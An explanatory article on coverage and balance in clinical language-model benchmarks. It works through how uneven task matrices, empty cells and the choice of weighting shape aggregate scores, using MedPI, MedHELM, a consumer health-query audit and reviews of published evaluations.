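# Coverage and balance in clinical benchmarks for language models: how uneven task matrices and empty cells affect aggregate safety scores

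## What is a task matrix, and what does a clinical benchmark's headline score average?

A clinical benchmark is a fixed set of medical cases with a method for grading a language model's responses to them. People now use language models to ask about symptoms, draft clinical notes and check treatment plans. Developers and hospitals compare models by their benchmark results, usually quoting a single headline score, which is typically an average over all the cases. The score depends on the model, but also on which cases the benchmark includes and how many there are of each kind. If a benchmark has ninety asthma cases and two pregnancy cases, its score mostly reflects how well the model handles asthma.

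### From one case to one number

Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025) gives an example of a case from MedHELM, a collection of medical benchmarks that researchers at Stanford and Microsoft built. The model receives a note about a 70-year-old man with badly controlled blood pressure, unstable clotting tests and an earlier bleed that needed a transfusion. It must give his HAS-BLED score, a tally of risk factors for bleeding. Grading requires an exact match with the reference answer, 4, so GPT-4o received credit for answering "4" and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B received none for answering "3".

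Most of what a clinician tells a patient has no answer key of that sort. To score free text, benchmark developers write a rubric, a list of criteria with a scale for each, and appoint clinicians or other language models as graders. Each quality on the rubric, such as clarity or the detection of drug interactions, is a scoring dimension. For MedHELM, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) had three models rate each free-text response from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and took the mean of the nine ratings. They compared this jury with clinicians on 56 items. Agreement between the jury and the clinicians was 0.47, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians. The confidence interval for the jury's figure runs from 0.10 to 0.69, so the small difference is weak evidence that the jury agrees with clinicians more than they agree with each other.

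A headline score therefore averages over ratings, then over cases, and often over whole benchmarks. At every level, a good result can make up for a bad one. This is called compensatory scoring. The mix of cases affects the score when the makers average over cases, and seeing that mix requires sorting the cases.

### A small invented matrix

A task matrix is a grid that sorts a benchmark's cases along two or more axes. *MedPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated consultations, sorts them by encounter reason, which is why the patient seeks care, and encounter objective, which is what the patient wants from the visit. The matrix below is an invented example with 100 cases. Each entry gives the number of cases and one model's mean score on them, out of 100.

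| Encounter reason | Diagnosis | Medication advice | Lifestyle advice | Whole row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 30 cases, 90 | 30 cases, 80 | 20 cases, 85 | 80 cases, 85.0 |
| Pregnancy | 8 cases, 50 | no cases | 2 cases, 70 | 10 cases, 54.0 |
| Routine check-up | no cases | 4 cases, 75 | 6 cases, 80 | 10 cases, 78.0 |
| Whole column | 38 cases, 81.6 | 34 cases, 79.4 | 28 cases, 82.9 | 100 cases, 81.2 |

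Each combination of a reason and an objective is a cell. Two cells here are empty cells, which have no cases. Pregnancy with lifestyle advice is a thin cell, which has too few cases to support a useful estimate for that cell alone. It has two cases, so a different result on one could move its mean by as much as 50 points. Row and column averages pool the cells along one line of the grid, and they can mislead in the same way as the total. The diagnosis column averages a high 81.6 because 30 of its 38 cases concern asthma, but the average for pregnant patients who want a diagnosis is 50.

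Any headline score of this kind has the form

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ,

where s is the mean score in a filled cell, w is the weight on that cell, k is the number of filled cells, and the weights add up to 1. The whole question is where the weights come from.

In a case-weighted average, every case counts equally, so each cell's weight is its share of the cases and the score is 81.2. In a cell-weighted average, every filled cell counts equally, so each of the seven weights is 1/7 and the score falls to 75.7. Target weights come from outside the benchmark and match a stated use. For example, if an antenatal clinic expects 30 percent of its requests to be pregnancy with diagnosis, 50 percent pregnancy with lifestyle advice and 20 percent check-ups with lifestyle advice, the score for that clinic is 0.3 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 + 0.2 × 80 = 66.

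All three figures come from the same model answers. The case-weighted figure describes how the model did on this particular set of cases. The cell-weighted figure gives every filled cell equal weight, so two cases about lifestyle in pregnancy count as much as thirty about diagnosing asthma. The clinic's figure is the most relevant to the clinic but also the least reliable, since half its weight rests on those same two cases. A real antenatal clinic would certainly also hear questions about medication, but that cell is empty, so the clinic has no score to weight, and the other two averages leave the cell out.

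The meaning of "equal" also depends on the unit. Bedi and colleagues report a macro-average in which each benchmark counts the same regardless of its size. This is a cell-weighted average if each benchmark is treated as a cell. But the benchmarks are spread unevenly across subject areas. In the later version of the collection, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), 12 of the 37 benchmarks concern clinical decision support and 5 concern administration. Weighting benchmarks equally therefore gives decision support about 32 percent of the macro-average and administration 14 percent, whether or not anyone intended that ratio.

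### Three things that "coverage" can mean

Strictly, coverage means which cells of a stated matrix contain cases, and how many. Balance means how closely the shares of cases across cells match a stated target, such as equal shares or the mix of real patient demand. "Good coverage" is used loosely to mean that a cell has at least one case, that it has enough cases, or that its share is right, and a benchmark can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

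Seven of the nine invented cells have at least one case, but how many have enough cases depends on the threshold. The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) surveys visits to doctors' offices. Its *2018 NAMCS Micro-Data File Documentation* treats an estimated number of visits as reliable only if the estimate is based on at least 30 sampled records and its standard error is no more than 30 percent of the estimate. Two of the invented cells, both for asthma, would meet the 30-record minimum. However, this rule is for visit counts, and NCHS applies other standards to proportions, which involve the width of the confidence interval. The 30-record minimum is therefore no more than a useful precedent for identifying cells with too few cases.

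The matrix alone does not show whether a share is right. Pregnancy makes up 10 percent of the invented cases, which might suit a general practice but would be far too low for an antenatal clinic. Thirty cases in each of the nine cells would satisfy the first two tests but match demand at almost no real clinic. A sample that matched demand exactly would have the opposite problem, with few cases for rare requests.

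MedHELM shows how much the two meanings can differ. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* describes its 37 benchmarks as giving full coverage because they reach all 22 of its subcategories of medical work. But 15 of those subcategories have only one benchmark each, which the paper lists as a limitation. The claim of full coverage also holds only at the subcategory level. The subcategories are divided into 121 tasks, such as checking drug interactions or triaging a patient's message. To reach all of them, the 37 benchmarks would have to test more than three tasks each on average.

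Coverage depends on how finely the axes are divided, and each added axis multiplies the number of cells. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) sorted 18,707 health queries using sixteen fields for context, topic and intent. Three of those fields alone (nine kinds of intent, three age bands, and single question or longer conversation) would make a matrix of 54 cells. A claim that a benchmark covers 90 percent of cells is therefore uninformative unless the reader knows which cells are meant.

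### How medicine sorts visits

Family doctors faced this problem when classifying patient visits. Until the 1980s, researchers coded primary care visits with the International Classification of Diseases, which suits death records and hospital statistics but lacks codes for many of the symptoms and requests that people bring to a general practitioner. In 1987 the World Organization of Family Doctors published an alternative, the International Classification of Primary Care (ICPC). As Ten Napel, van Boven and colleagues (2022) explain in *Improving Primary Health Care Data With ICPC-3*, the ICPC records the reason for the encounter, the diagnosis and the process of care as separate items. For example, the reason could be leg pain, the diagnosis sciatica and the process physiotherapy.

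ICPC is itself a grid. *The role of area level social deprivation on childhood and adolescent consultation* describes the first edition as 17 chapters, mostly for body systems, crossed with seven components such as symptoms, test results and diseases. According to *The fractured lens* (Soler, Buono and colleagues, 2024), a diagnosis or reason for a visit got its own class, where possible, if it occurred at least once per 1,000 patient years. Rarer ones were grouped into classes that the classifiers call ragbags. This avoids classes with very few cases, but it groups unlike things together.

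The third edition, ICPC-3, instead divides some visits more finely. It has 35 classes for prevention visits, where ICPC-2 had one. A benchmark with twenty cases about vaccination and screening would fill the single prevention class in ICPC-2, but the same cases would leave at least 15 classes empty in ICPC-3.

Soler and colleagues object to much of this revision. They argue that its finer codes will almost certainly produce classes with few or no real visits, making the data less precise, and that some combinations make no clinical sense, such as an electrical tracing for family planning. They are a party to the dispute, having sat on a task group whose advice the revisers largely did not follow. Ten Napel and colleagues defend the new classes as a better picture of preventive care. Both can be right, because the finer grid records more about each visit but leaves fewer visits in each class.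 The nonsensical combinations matter for benchmarks too, because an empty cell may be a gap in testing or a request that no patient would make.

In the American surveys, statisticians have deliberately used broader categories when data were sparse. The 2018 National Ambulatory Medical Care Survey obtained records of 9,953 visits from only 496 physicians. The National Center for Health Statistics judged that this was too few physicians for reliable estimates by region or by 14 specialty groups, so it removed both variables from the public file and kept a grouping of specialties into three categories. The survey also offers a model for target weights, because it weights each sampled visit so that the whole sample represents visits across the country.

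The meaning of "reason" in such figures matters if they are used as benchmark targets. The survey codes up to five reasons in the patient's own terms, under headings such as symptoms, treatment and test results. A separate box records the "major reason" for the visit, with choices like new problem or preventive care. NCHS warns that this box holds the physician's assessment, not the reason the patient gave. The data are also ageing. *National Ambulatory Medical Care Survey (NAMCS) National Hospital Ambulatory Care Survey (NHAMCS)*, a guide from the Society of General Internal Medicine, gives 2019 as the last year patient records were collected for the office survey.

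Real visits can also be too complex for a single cell. Ten Napel and colleagues describe a woman who comes in with fever and joint pain, mentions an irritated eye, and wants a flu shot. Her visit involves three separate problems, but a two-axis matrix would give the case only one reason and one objective.

### Blueprints, and what a test leaves out

Medical schools have the closest precedent for a task matrix. In an objective structured clinical examination, students move through timed stations and perform a clinical task at each, often with an actor as the patient. No school can examine everything, so examiners draw up a blueprint, a table that sets how many stations or questions go to each topic and skill. *Strengthening the planning and design of Objective Structured Clinical Examinations* recommends that every part of the curriculum get its proportional share, and that the planning tool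 show how the content is weighted. Some schools write down the weights, as in the nursing examination that *Bridging Self‐Assessment Gaps* describes, where each of ten stations has a percentage load for each competence it tests.

Blueprints can have empty cells too. In the blueprint for a surgery examination in *Development and Implementation of an Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)*, abdominal pain is marked under all five skills, from history-taking to communication, while the neck and the chest are marked only under clinical examination. *Is Cronbach’s alpha sufficient for assessing the reliability of the OSCE* reports that an 18-station internal medicine examination left out neurology because the students took it as a separate course, so a reader of the results knows what is missing and why.

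Examiners want a blueprint to give a test content validity, meaning that the test's content matches what it is supposed to measure. In *Students’ performance in the different clinical skills assessed in OSCE*, the standard is how well the content maps onto the course's learning objectives. Benchmark makers have no equivalent list to work from. Rajkomar and colleagues found no standard scheme for describing health queries to language models and had to write their own.

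MedHELM also wrote its own list of tasks and had 29 clinicians review it. The clinicians put 96.7 percent of the subcategories into the intended category, which shows that the labels are clear but not that the list is complete. They rated the tasks 4.21 out of 5 on average for comprehensiveness and submitted 107 comments, after which the list grew from 98 tasks to 121. The review is a sensible check, and about as close as a benchmark has come to an examiner's blueprint, but it tests only the list of tasks, not the cases within each task.

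In testing, construct under-representation means that a test omits or barely covers part of the ability it claims to measure (the construct), such as giving safe medical advice. The score then describes something narrower than its name suggests. This gap in the evidence implies nothing about how the model would do on the missing part. Rajkomar and colleagues claim that benchmarks offer no basis for judging the categories they omit, not that models do worse there. In the invented matrix, the blank cell for pregnancy and medication advice shows readers that evidence is missing. The matrix also has no row for childhood infections, but nothing in the table marks that omission.

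## What does a real matrix with empty cells look like?

MedPI's published matrix has nine encounter reasons and five encounter objectives, which makes 45 cells, 11 of them empty. Fajardo and colleagues at the company Lumos AI ran nine language models through 7,097 simulated consultations on the other 34. They found that all nine models did badly in many respects, particularly at differential diagnosis (listing and ranking the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms), though the evidence on differential diagnosis comes from two cells.

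### How MedPI produces a score

Each case begins with a synthetic health record. A modified version of Synthea, a program that generates artificial patient histories, supplies the diagnoses, medications, allergies, laboratory results and vital signs. The 366 records, one for each simulated patient, contain no clinical notes or images.

A language model then plays the patient. It draws on memories built from the record, each with a date, an importance score and ratings for 27 emotions. After every message from the doctor, another language model updates the patient's emotional state, so a patient who distrusts the doctor may hold information back.

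The model under test plays the doctor. The only patient details in its prompt are the name and the encounter reason, such as "seizure disorder", and the model is instructed to hold a normal consultation in everyday language. The prompt leaves out the encounter objective, so the model has to find out what the patient wants. In Fajardo and colleagues' example, a woman whose seizures have become more frequent starts by asking about neurostimulation devices, diets and surgery, because her objective is treatment advice. Half of the consultations last 13 messages or fewer, and the software stops any that reach 50.

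Finally, models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family judge the transcript. For each category of related dimensions, the judge first writes an imaginary panel discussion, then marks every dimension from 1 to 4. The researchers convert these marks to percentages from 0 to 100. They group the 105 dimensions into 29 categories, and the categories into MedPI's seven headline scores, such as Communication Skills and Patient Safety & Care. These scores are not all based on the same patients.

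### Nine reasons, five objectives

The matrix shows how many of the 366 patients belong to each cell. A dash marks an empty cell.

| Reason for the visit | Lifestyle advice | Medication advice | Screening | Treatment advice | Diagnosis | All objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| Anxiety | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| Lupus | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | – | 48 |
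| Seizure disorder | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | – | 48 |
| Asthma | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | – | 48 |
| Dermatitis | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | – | 48 |
| Wellness check-up | 12 | 12 | – | – | – | 24 |
| Breast cancer | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | – | 24 |
| Pregnancy | 3 | – | 3 | – | – | 6 |
| All reasons | 93 | 90 | 81 | 78 | 24 | 366 |

The filled cells are fairly even in size. Twenty-eight have 12 patients each, the four breast cancer cells have six each, and the two pregnancy cells have three each. The main problem is the empty cells, which include seven of the nine diagnosis cells, the pregnancy cells for medication and treatment advice, and the check-up cells for screening and treatment advice. The filled cells are also small. None reaches the 30-record minimum that NCHS sets for visit counts, and neither does the whole diagnosis column.

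Some of the empty cells may be harmless. A healthy person who comes for a routine check-up usually has no condition to treat. Some diagnosis cells may be empty because the doctor model sees the encounter reason before the conversation starts, and "lupus" would give the answer away. Anxiety and depression are names for feelings as well as disorders, so a patient could plausibly book under either without having a diagnosis. These explanations are guesses, because the paper gives no reason for any of the empty cells. They also would not explain all of them, since screening is an obvious purpose for a check-up and pregnant patients do ask about medication.

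The abstract illustrates the matrix with three reasons (anxiety, pregnancy and wellness check-up) and three objectives (diagnosis, lifestyle advice and medication advice). Three of those nine combinations are empty, including pregnancy with medication advice, but a reader can't tell this from the abstract alone.

### Tracing the diagnosis finding to its cells

The judges mark 46 of the 105 dimensions, including clarity, empathy and factual accuracy, in every consultation. Each of the other 59 applies to only one objective.

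| Objective | Dimensions for this objective only | Patients | Encounter reasons with patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 16 | 24 | 2 of 9 |
| Lifestyle advice | 10 | 93 | 9 of 9 |
| Medical screening | 9 | 81 | 8 of 9 |
| Medication advice | 13 | 90 | 8 of 9 |
| Treatment advice | 11 | 78 | 7 of 9 |

Diagnosis has the most dimensions of its own and the fewest patients, all of whom came about anxiety or depression. Four of its 16 dimensions make up the differential-diagnosis category. They cover whether the list of possible conditions is complete, whether its order is sensible, whether the doctor avoided biases such as fixing on the first idea, and whether rare but serious conditions appear when they should. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 15 percent or less on all four, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 10 percent or less. Fajardo and colleagues reasonably advise caution in relying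 on such models for differential diagnosis, but these scores are not evidence about how the models would diagnose asthma, lupus or a seizure disorder.

The finding looks fairly solid within the two cells. The poor results across so many models support it, but less than they might seem to, because all the models were tested on the same 24 patients, with the same prompt and the same family of judges. The prompt may have contributed to the problem, since a doctor model given the word "anxiety" before the first message could easily settle on anxiety too early.

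*Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025) provides some outside support from medical experts. The experts reviewed 299 mistakes extracted from consultations generated with MedPI and confirmed 211 distinct mistakes. In many of these, a doctor model attributed chest tightness to anxiety without properly checking for heart disease. In one case, the doctor model started a patient with high blood pressure, chest tightness and palpitations on an anti-anxiety drug without recommending an in-person examination.

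The experts rejected more than a quarter of the mistakes they reviewed. This share is not an error rate for the AI judges, because the experts could also reject an item if the test question made from the mistake was flawed, and they did not look for mistakes that the judges had missed.

The diagnostic reasoning dimension could provide evidence about diagnosis from all 366 patients, because the judges mark it in every consultation and its definition includes considering a differential diagnosis. Fajardo and colleagues do not name it among any model's weakest dimensions. The weakness may therefore be narrower than the abstract suggests, or a model may earn enough marks for other parts of its reasoning to hide it. Scores by cell would help decide between these explanations, but the paper does not include them.

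All nine models also scored 20 percent or less on explaining the limitations of tests, such as the chance of a false positive. This weakness gets less attention, but the evidence for it is broader. It comes from 81 patients and eight of the nine encounter reasons, so the finding does not depend on two mental health conditions. Some of the low scores could come from consultations in which no test result came up.

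The 24 diagnosis patients also affect Core Medical Competence, one of the seven broad scores. Four of its six categories apply only to diagnosis cases. Those four categories make up two thirds of the score if the researchers averaged all six equally, but only about 12 percent if they pooled every mark from every consultation. The paper's description fits either method.

Empty cells can also distort comparisons between conditions. Lumos AI's *MedPI Eval*, a companion web page, shows each model's score by condition, and each score combines several tasks. But only anxiety and depression have diagnosis tasks. Suppose a model scores 40 on diagnosis and 70 on every other objective, whatever the condition. If each objective counts equally, the model gets 64 for anxiety and 70 for asthma, although it handles the two conditions equally well.

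### Drug safety in pregnancy

A hospital would probably look first at Patient Safety & Care, where GPT-5 averaged between 60 and 70 percent. This score combines three categories. The judges mark two of them, patient care and ethical practice, in every consultation. The third is medication safety, which covers whether the doctor notices drug interactions, recognizes conditions that rule a drug out, and arranges follow-up tests. The judges mark it only in the 90 medication-advice cases, and none of those patients came because of a pregnancy.

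MedPI has a second set of dimensions for unsuitable treatments, which counts toward a different score, Therapeutic Management. These dimensions apply only to treatment-advice cases, and pregnancy has none of those either, since its six patients want lifestyle advice or screening. A doctor model could still lose marks on the general safety dimension for recommending a harmful drug to one of them, but there is little reason to recommend any drug in these cases.

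MedPI has some evidence about drugs in pregnancy, because a patient who comes about seizures may also be pregnant. Two of the mistakes confirmed in the expert review by Proniakin and colleagues involve this situation. In one, a pregnant patient had stopped taking her seizure medication and was having auras, the sensations that can precede a seizure. The doctor model suggested seeing a neurologist in one to two weeks, but she needed an appointment within 48 hours. Fajardo and colleagues do not count pregnancies outside the pregnancy row, so the number of such patients is unclear. The table does show that no medication-advice or treatment-advice case has pregnancy as the reason for the visit.

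*A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025), also from Lumos AI, includes a case that shows what could go wrong in such a visit. A clinician describes an emergency patient with heart failure and fluid in her lungs, mentions that a Doppler scan picked up two heart tones, and asks which ACE inhibitor to give. The second heart tone is the sign that she is pregnant, and ACE inhibitors can harm a fetus. The model recommended one anyway, with a dose, and pregnancy appeared only in a list of general cautions.

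Models failed about 60 percent of the 96 questions in that benchmark. This overstates how often they fail on ordinary questions, because the experts wrote 345 questions and kept only ones that a model had already answered wrongly. *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) also tests for dosage errors, among other failures, in 47 women's health scenarios. Results like these are useful alongside MedPI, but they can't be copied directly into its empty cells because they come from different tasks and grading schemes.

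### Fewer conversations than planned

The number of conversations per patient also limits the evidence in a cell. Fajardo and colleagues aimed for up to three conversations between each model and each patient, since a model may do well once and badly the next time. Three per patient would make 1,098 conversations per model, but eight of the models have between 830 and 837, and MedGemma, Google's medical model, has 421. The researchers attribute the shortfall to generation errors and other operational issues, which left between one and three conversations per patient.

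For MedGemma, this means at least 311 of the 366 patients had only one conversation. For the other eight models, a cell of 12 patients would have about 27 conversations if the losses were spread evenly, but it could have from 12 to 36. A pregnancy cell could have from three to nine.

The totals give some reason to doubt that the losses were spread evenly across the cells. If conversations had failed independently and at the same rate, the highest and lowest of the eight totals would typically differ by about 40, but they differ by only seven. This suggests a common cause, such as a batch of patients that the researchers ran fewer times with every model, which could easily have removed many more conversations from some cells than from others.

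The paper does not report how many conversations are in each cell. Fajardo and colleagues say the released files include the patient identifier, encounter reason, encounter objective and scores, which should be enough to count them. Anyone doing so would also need to check the version, because Lumos AI's companion page lists 7,010 conversations and 31 competencies, while the paper lists 7,097 conversations and 29 categories.

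Even with a full set of conversations, the cells would contain few patients. Three conversations with one patient show how much a model's behavior varies, but they all concern the same medical history, so a cell with three pregnant patients covers only three pregnancies, however many conversations it includes.

### Adding age as a third axis

Many clinical questions involve a third characteristic, such as the patient's age. MedPI has 142 patients aged 21 to 34, 26 aged 35 to 49, 18 aged 50 to 64, and 180 aged 65 or over. Dividing the 34 filled cells by these four age bands produces 136 smaller cells, with an average of 2.7 patients each. Many must be empty, because the 18 patients aged 50 to 64 leave at least 16 of the original 34 cells with nobody in that band, and the 26 aged 35 to 49 leave at least eight with nobody in theirs.

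If a cell of 12 patients matched the overall age pattern, about five would be under 35, six would be 65 or over, and one would be between 35 and 64. Someone studying how a model advises middle-aged people with lupus about medication might therefore find one suitable patient or none. No patients are under 21, so the asthma and dermatitis rows include no children.

Ethnicity is just as uneven. Two thirds of the patients are Asian and only 21 are white, so at least 13 of the filled cells have no white patients. Fajardo and colleagues acknowledge that the demographics are unrealistic in places and say they did not try to match any real population. That is a fair choice for a general comparison of models, but readers can learn little about differences between age or ethnic groups from an average over all 366 patients.

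### What the paper discloses about its limits

All the patient and conversation counts above come from the researchers' tables or are calculated from them. Fajardo and colleagues print the matrix, mark every empty cell, and state in the introduction that the conversations cover 34 scenarios. An appendix lists the objective each dimension applies to. They have also released the transcripts, the scores and the judges' reasons, so other researchers can check much of the work.

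The paper's limitations section covers the simulation and the scoring but does not mention the matrix or its empty cells. Language models played the synthetic patients, the doctors and the judges, and the researchers do not know how closely the judges agree with medical experts. All the judges came from one model family, as did one of the models under test. The researchers also did not measure how much the scores would change with different judges or prompts.

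The paper's plans for future work do not mention the empty cells either. The plans call for an evaluation based on the expected patient demographics before any hospital uses such models. This would make the patients more representative but would not add new combinations of reason and objective. The paper also does not include the words "in patients with anxiety or depression" in its finding on differential diagnosis, which would have made the scope clear.

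Fajardo and colleagues submitted the paper in December 2025, so all nine models are at least a year old and their scores are not evidence about current models. Anyone can run newer models on the same patients, but the new scores would have the same 11 gaps.

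## Which clinical situations do current benchmarks leave out?

MedPI has no cases in which a patient comes about a pregnancy and wants advice on medication, and other public benchmarks have few. Rajkomar and colleagues at Apple sorted 18,707 health queries from six benchmarks and found 44 about whether a medicine is safe during pregnancy or breastfeeding. They also found few queries about several other situations, including suicidal thoughts and the care of older people. Other researchers have audited the wider literature, and some benchmark developers now publish lists of what they cover. Some gaps appear almost everywhere, but others depend on the labels an auditor uses.

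### An audit of six consumer benchmarks

The six benchmarks contain very different kinds of queries. HealthSearchQA and MashQA contain questions like those people type into a search engine, with a median length of seven or eight words. MedRedQA contains much longer posts from online forums where doctors answer. HealthBench, from OpenAI, contains conversations with a chatbot, though more than half of the consumer ones are a single message. The last two benchmarks contain prompts built from Fitbit sleep and fitness data. Rajkomar and colleagues started with 20,034 queries and removed 1,327 that seemed to come from health professionals.

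GPT-5.2 then tagged most of the queries on the sixteen fields, which include the person's age group, the medical topic and what the person wanted. A simpler, rule-based program tagged the Fitbit prompts. It marked all 1,750 fitness prompts as concerning obesity, so the researchers discarded its condition tags.

To check the GPT-5.2 tags, they had Claude Opus 4.5 tag 4,967 of the HealthBench queries with the same instructions. The two models agreed on 90 percent of tags. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two physicians also reviewed 80 HealthBench queries, half of them chosen because the models had disagreed, and judged about 97 percent of GPT-5.2's tags reasonable.

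The 97 percent figure probably overstates the tagger's accuracy, because a tag can be reasonable without being the one a physician would have chosen. The researchers' more cautious estimate is 90 to 92 percent, which is accurate enough to support the largest differences in the audit. Even if every question with the wrong purpose tag were really about managing a chronic disease, the share of such questions would rise from 5.5 percent to about 16 percent, still far below chronic disease management's share of doctors' visits. Counts of rare topics are less reliable. The physicians reviewed tags for risk, purpose and broad topic, but not for specific conditions such as suicidal ideation, and neither check included the forum posts.

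The table compares the purposes of the queries with the main reasons for visits to doctors' offices in the United States.

| Purpose | All six benchmarks | HealthBench only | US office visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic condition | 5.5% | 8.0% | 39% |
| Prevention and screening | 2.7% | 7.2% | 23% |
| Checking symptoms, or a new problem | 24.2% | 37.5% | 24% |
| Medication questions | 9.0% | 19.7% | no matching category |
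| Learning about a health topic | 29.3% | 7.7% | no matching category |
| Wellness and lifestyle | 20.8% | 7.3% | no matching category |

HealthBench has its own column because developers quote scores on single benchmarks, and nobody publishes an average over these six. The pooled shares also depend heavily on which benchmarks the researchers picked. For example, the Fitbit prompts alone account for 3,271 of the 3,898 wellness queries.

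### Are doctors' visits the right comparison?

People go to chatbots and doctors for different things. Few people would book an appointment to ask what the thyroid does, and many prevention visits are for vaccines or smear tests, which a chatbot can't provide. Rajkomar and colleagues accept that the visit data are only an approximate standard. A record of what people ask chatbots would be a better target for a consumer benchmark.

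The categories don't match well either. Each query is assigned only one purpose, so a question about the side effects of a diabetes drug counts as a medication question, although a doctor might record the same concern under chronic disease. The visit figures also reflect the physician's view of the major reason for the visit, not the patient's.

The gap in chronic care remains after accounting for both objections, but it gets smaller. If all 1,680 medication questions and all 906 questions about test results counted as chronic care, its share of queries would be 19 percent, about half its share of visits. If we compare only the three purposes that have an equivalent among visits, chronic care makes up 17 percent of queries and 45 percent of visits. Benchmarks for consumers probably do have too few questions about living with a long-term illness, but the "7-fold gap" that the researchers report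 overstates the imbalance.

A low share also doesn't always mean too few cases. The six benchmarks have 1,037 queries about managing a chronic condition, which is plenty for a separate average. These queries have little influence on a case-weighted score, but a developer could fix that by reporting them separately. Rajkomar and colleagues overstate the gap when they write that benchmarks provide "no evaluation evidence for these categories at all". They acknowledge that the audit doesn't establish whether models do worse on the neglected topics.

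### Where the numbers really are small

Suicidal ideation is a clearer gap. The audit found 73 queries that mention it, and 62 of these are forum posts in MedRedQA. Only nine are in the newest group of benchmarks, HealthBench and the Fitbit sets. All nine must come from HealthBench, since the Fitbit prompts have no condition tags. Self-harm appears in 36 queries, five of them in the newest group.

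Of the 73 queries, 69 are single messages and only four are conversations in which the person and the model exchange several messages. A chatbot that responds well to one alarming message could still handle the rest of the conversation badly, for example by dropping the subject when the person changes it. Four conversations are too few to measure how often that happens or to support a useful score. The researchers don't report how common such conversations are in real use, so the audit doesn't establish that their share of the queries is too low.

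In the audit, 4.6 percent of queries (861) concern people aged 65 or over, which it contrasts with their high rate of doctors' visits (550 a year per 100 people, compared with 173 for adults aged 18 to 44). This share needs careful interpretation because the other adult queries, 89 percent of the total, are labelled "age unspecified". Most of the short search questions don't mention an age, and many could apply equally well to someone of 30 or 80. The benchmarks rarely test whether a model takes age into account, which is a more accurate description than the researchers' claim that they test a "standard adult".

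Of the 861 queries, 659 are Fitbit prompts. These describe only 189 cases, all about sleep or exercise, because the researchers created several prompts from each person's data, three for sleep and five for fitness. The other four benchmarks have 202 queries that identify the person as 65 or over, or 1.3 percent of their total. Few of the benchmarks' questions can therefore test what makes prescribing for older people difficult, such as several illnesses at once and a long list of medicines.

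Children appear in 1,190 queries, or 6.4 percent. Malaria appears in 39 and tuberculosis in 25, although the two diseases together kill more than 1.8 million people a year. These numbers partly reflect the benchmarks' language, since five of the six are entirely in English and all 682 queries in other languages come from HealthBench.

Medical documents are also scarce. Laboratory results appear in 5.2 percent of queries, and text copied from a medical record appears in 0.6 percent, or 110 queries. Rajkomar and colleagues argue that patients increasingly bring such documents to chatbots. They don't say how often, so the right share is unknown. Still, those 110 queries would have to cover discharge summaries, pathology reports and doctors' notes of every kind.

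Even these counts depend on whether they include every query that mentions a condition or only those where it is the main topic. The 73 queries about suicidal ideation include every mention, and only 40 have it as their main topic. For diabetes, the researchers quote the 244 queries where it is the main topic, although 350 mention it. They report that diabetes, high blood pressure and obesity together make up less than 3 percent of the queries, but the figure could be as high as 3.8 percent if mentions are counted. The difference is small here, but readers who compare conditions within the audit need to check that the queries were counted the same way.

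### What reviews of published studies add

Six benchmarks are a small part of the literature. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 studies that tested a language model on a health task and reported a numerical result. The search for studies took place in January 2025, before MedHELM, HealthBench and MedPI came out, so the review describes an earlier stage of the field.

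Internal medicine was the most common specialty, with 57 studies (23.1 percent), followed by surgery with 40 and radiology with 35. Obstetrics and gynecology had 12, pediatrics 11, psychiatry seven and general practice three. Ophthalmology had 24, more than three times as many as psychiatry. Some of this imbalance may arise because exam questions and standard cases are easier to find in some specialties than in others, but the review did not test that.

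These are counts of studies, not cases, so a study with twenty questions counts as much as one with five thousand. The shares therefore reflect where researchers have been active more than how much evidence exists. GPT-5 mini assigned the specialties. Matsuoka and colleagues used an automated consistency check to validate how it sorted quality measures, but no human raters checked the categories, so a count as low as three could easily be off by one or two.

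The review also sorted the studies by the qualities they measured. Accuracy was the most common, with 143 studies, followed by fairness and inclusiveness, with 93. Only two studies measured privacy protection, and none measured security. The review's keywords help explain the surprisingly high count for fairness and inclusiveness. "Concise" and "comprehensive" both count toward it, so a study that asked whether answers were comprehensive could be part of the 93 without having compared any groups of patients. The keywords are less likely to explain the near absence of privacy and security. Matsuoka and colleagues rightly describe it as a gap in testing and reporting, which leaves open how well models protect privacy.

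An earlier systematic review, published in JAMA in 2025 and also led by Suhana Bedi of the MedHELM project, classified evaluations by task and data source. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* cites its findings that only 5 percent of the evaluations used real patient records and that 64 percent prioritized licensing exams and diagnostic tasks. The preprint by Bedi and colleagues makes the stronger claim that these evaluations "focus only on" exams and diagnosis, though a study can prioritize diagnosis and still test something else.

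The 5 percent figure matters for coverage because real records contain contradictions, missing information and local abbreviations. A benchmark could have cases in every specialty without testing whether a model detects conflicting notes about a patient's allergies. A matrix of reasons and objectives, like MedPI's, would not reveal that omission either.

### MedHELM's complete coverage

To fix these problems, MedHELM's developers listed medical tasks first and then looked for benchmarks to cover them. But their claim of complete coverage holds only for subcategories, not for every task within them. The treatment planning subcategory, for example, includes checking for drug interactions, screening for reasons not to give a treatment, predicting how a patient will respond, and judging whether the patient can get the treatment at all. The published paper gives two example benchmarks for this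 subcategory. In MTSamples, a model writes a treatment plan from a medical report, and in Medec, it looks for errors in a medical text. Either could involve a drug interaction by chance. But none of the ten benchmarks that the preprint lists under clinical decision support is specifically about drug interactions, so a good score in that category is weak evidence that a model would catch one.

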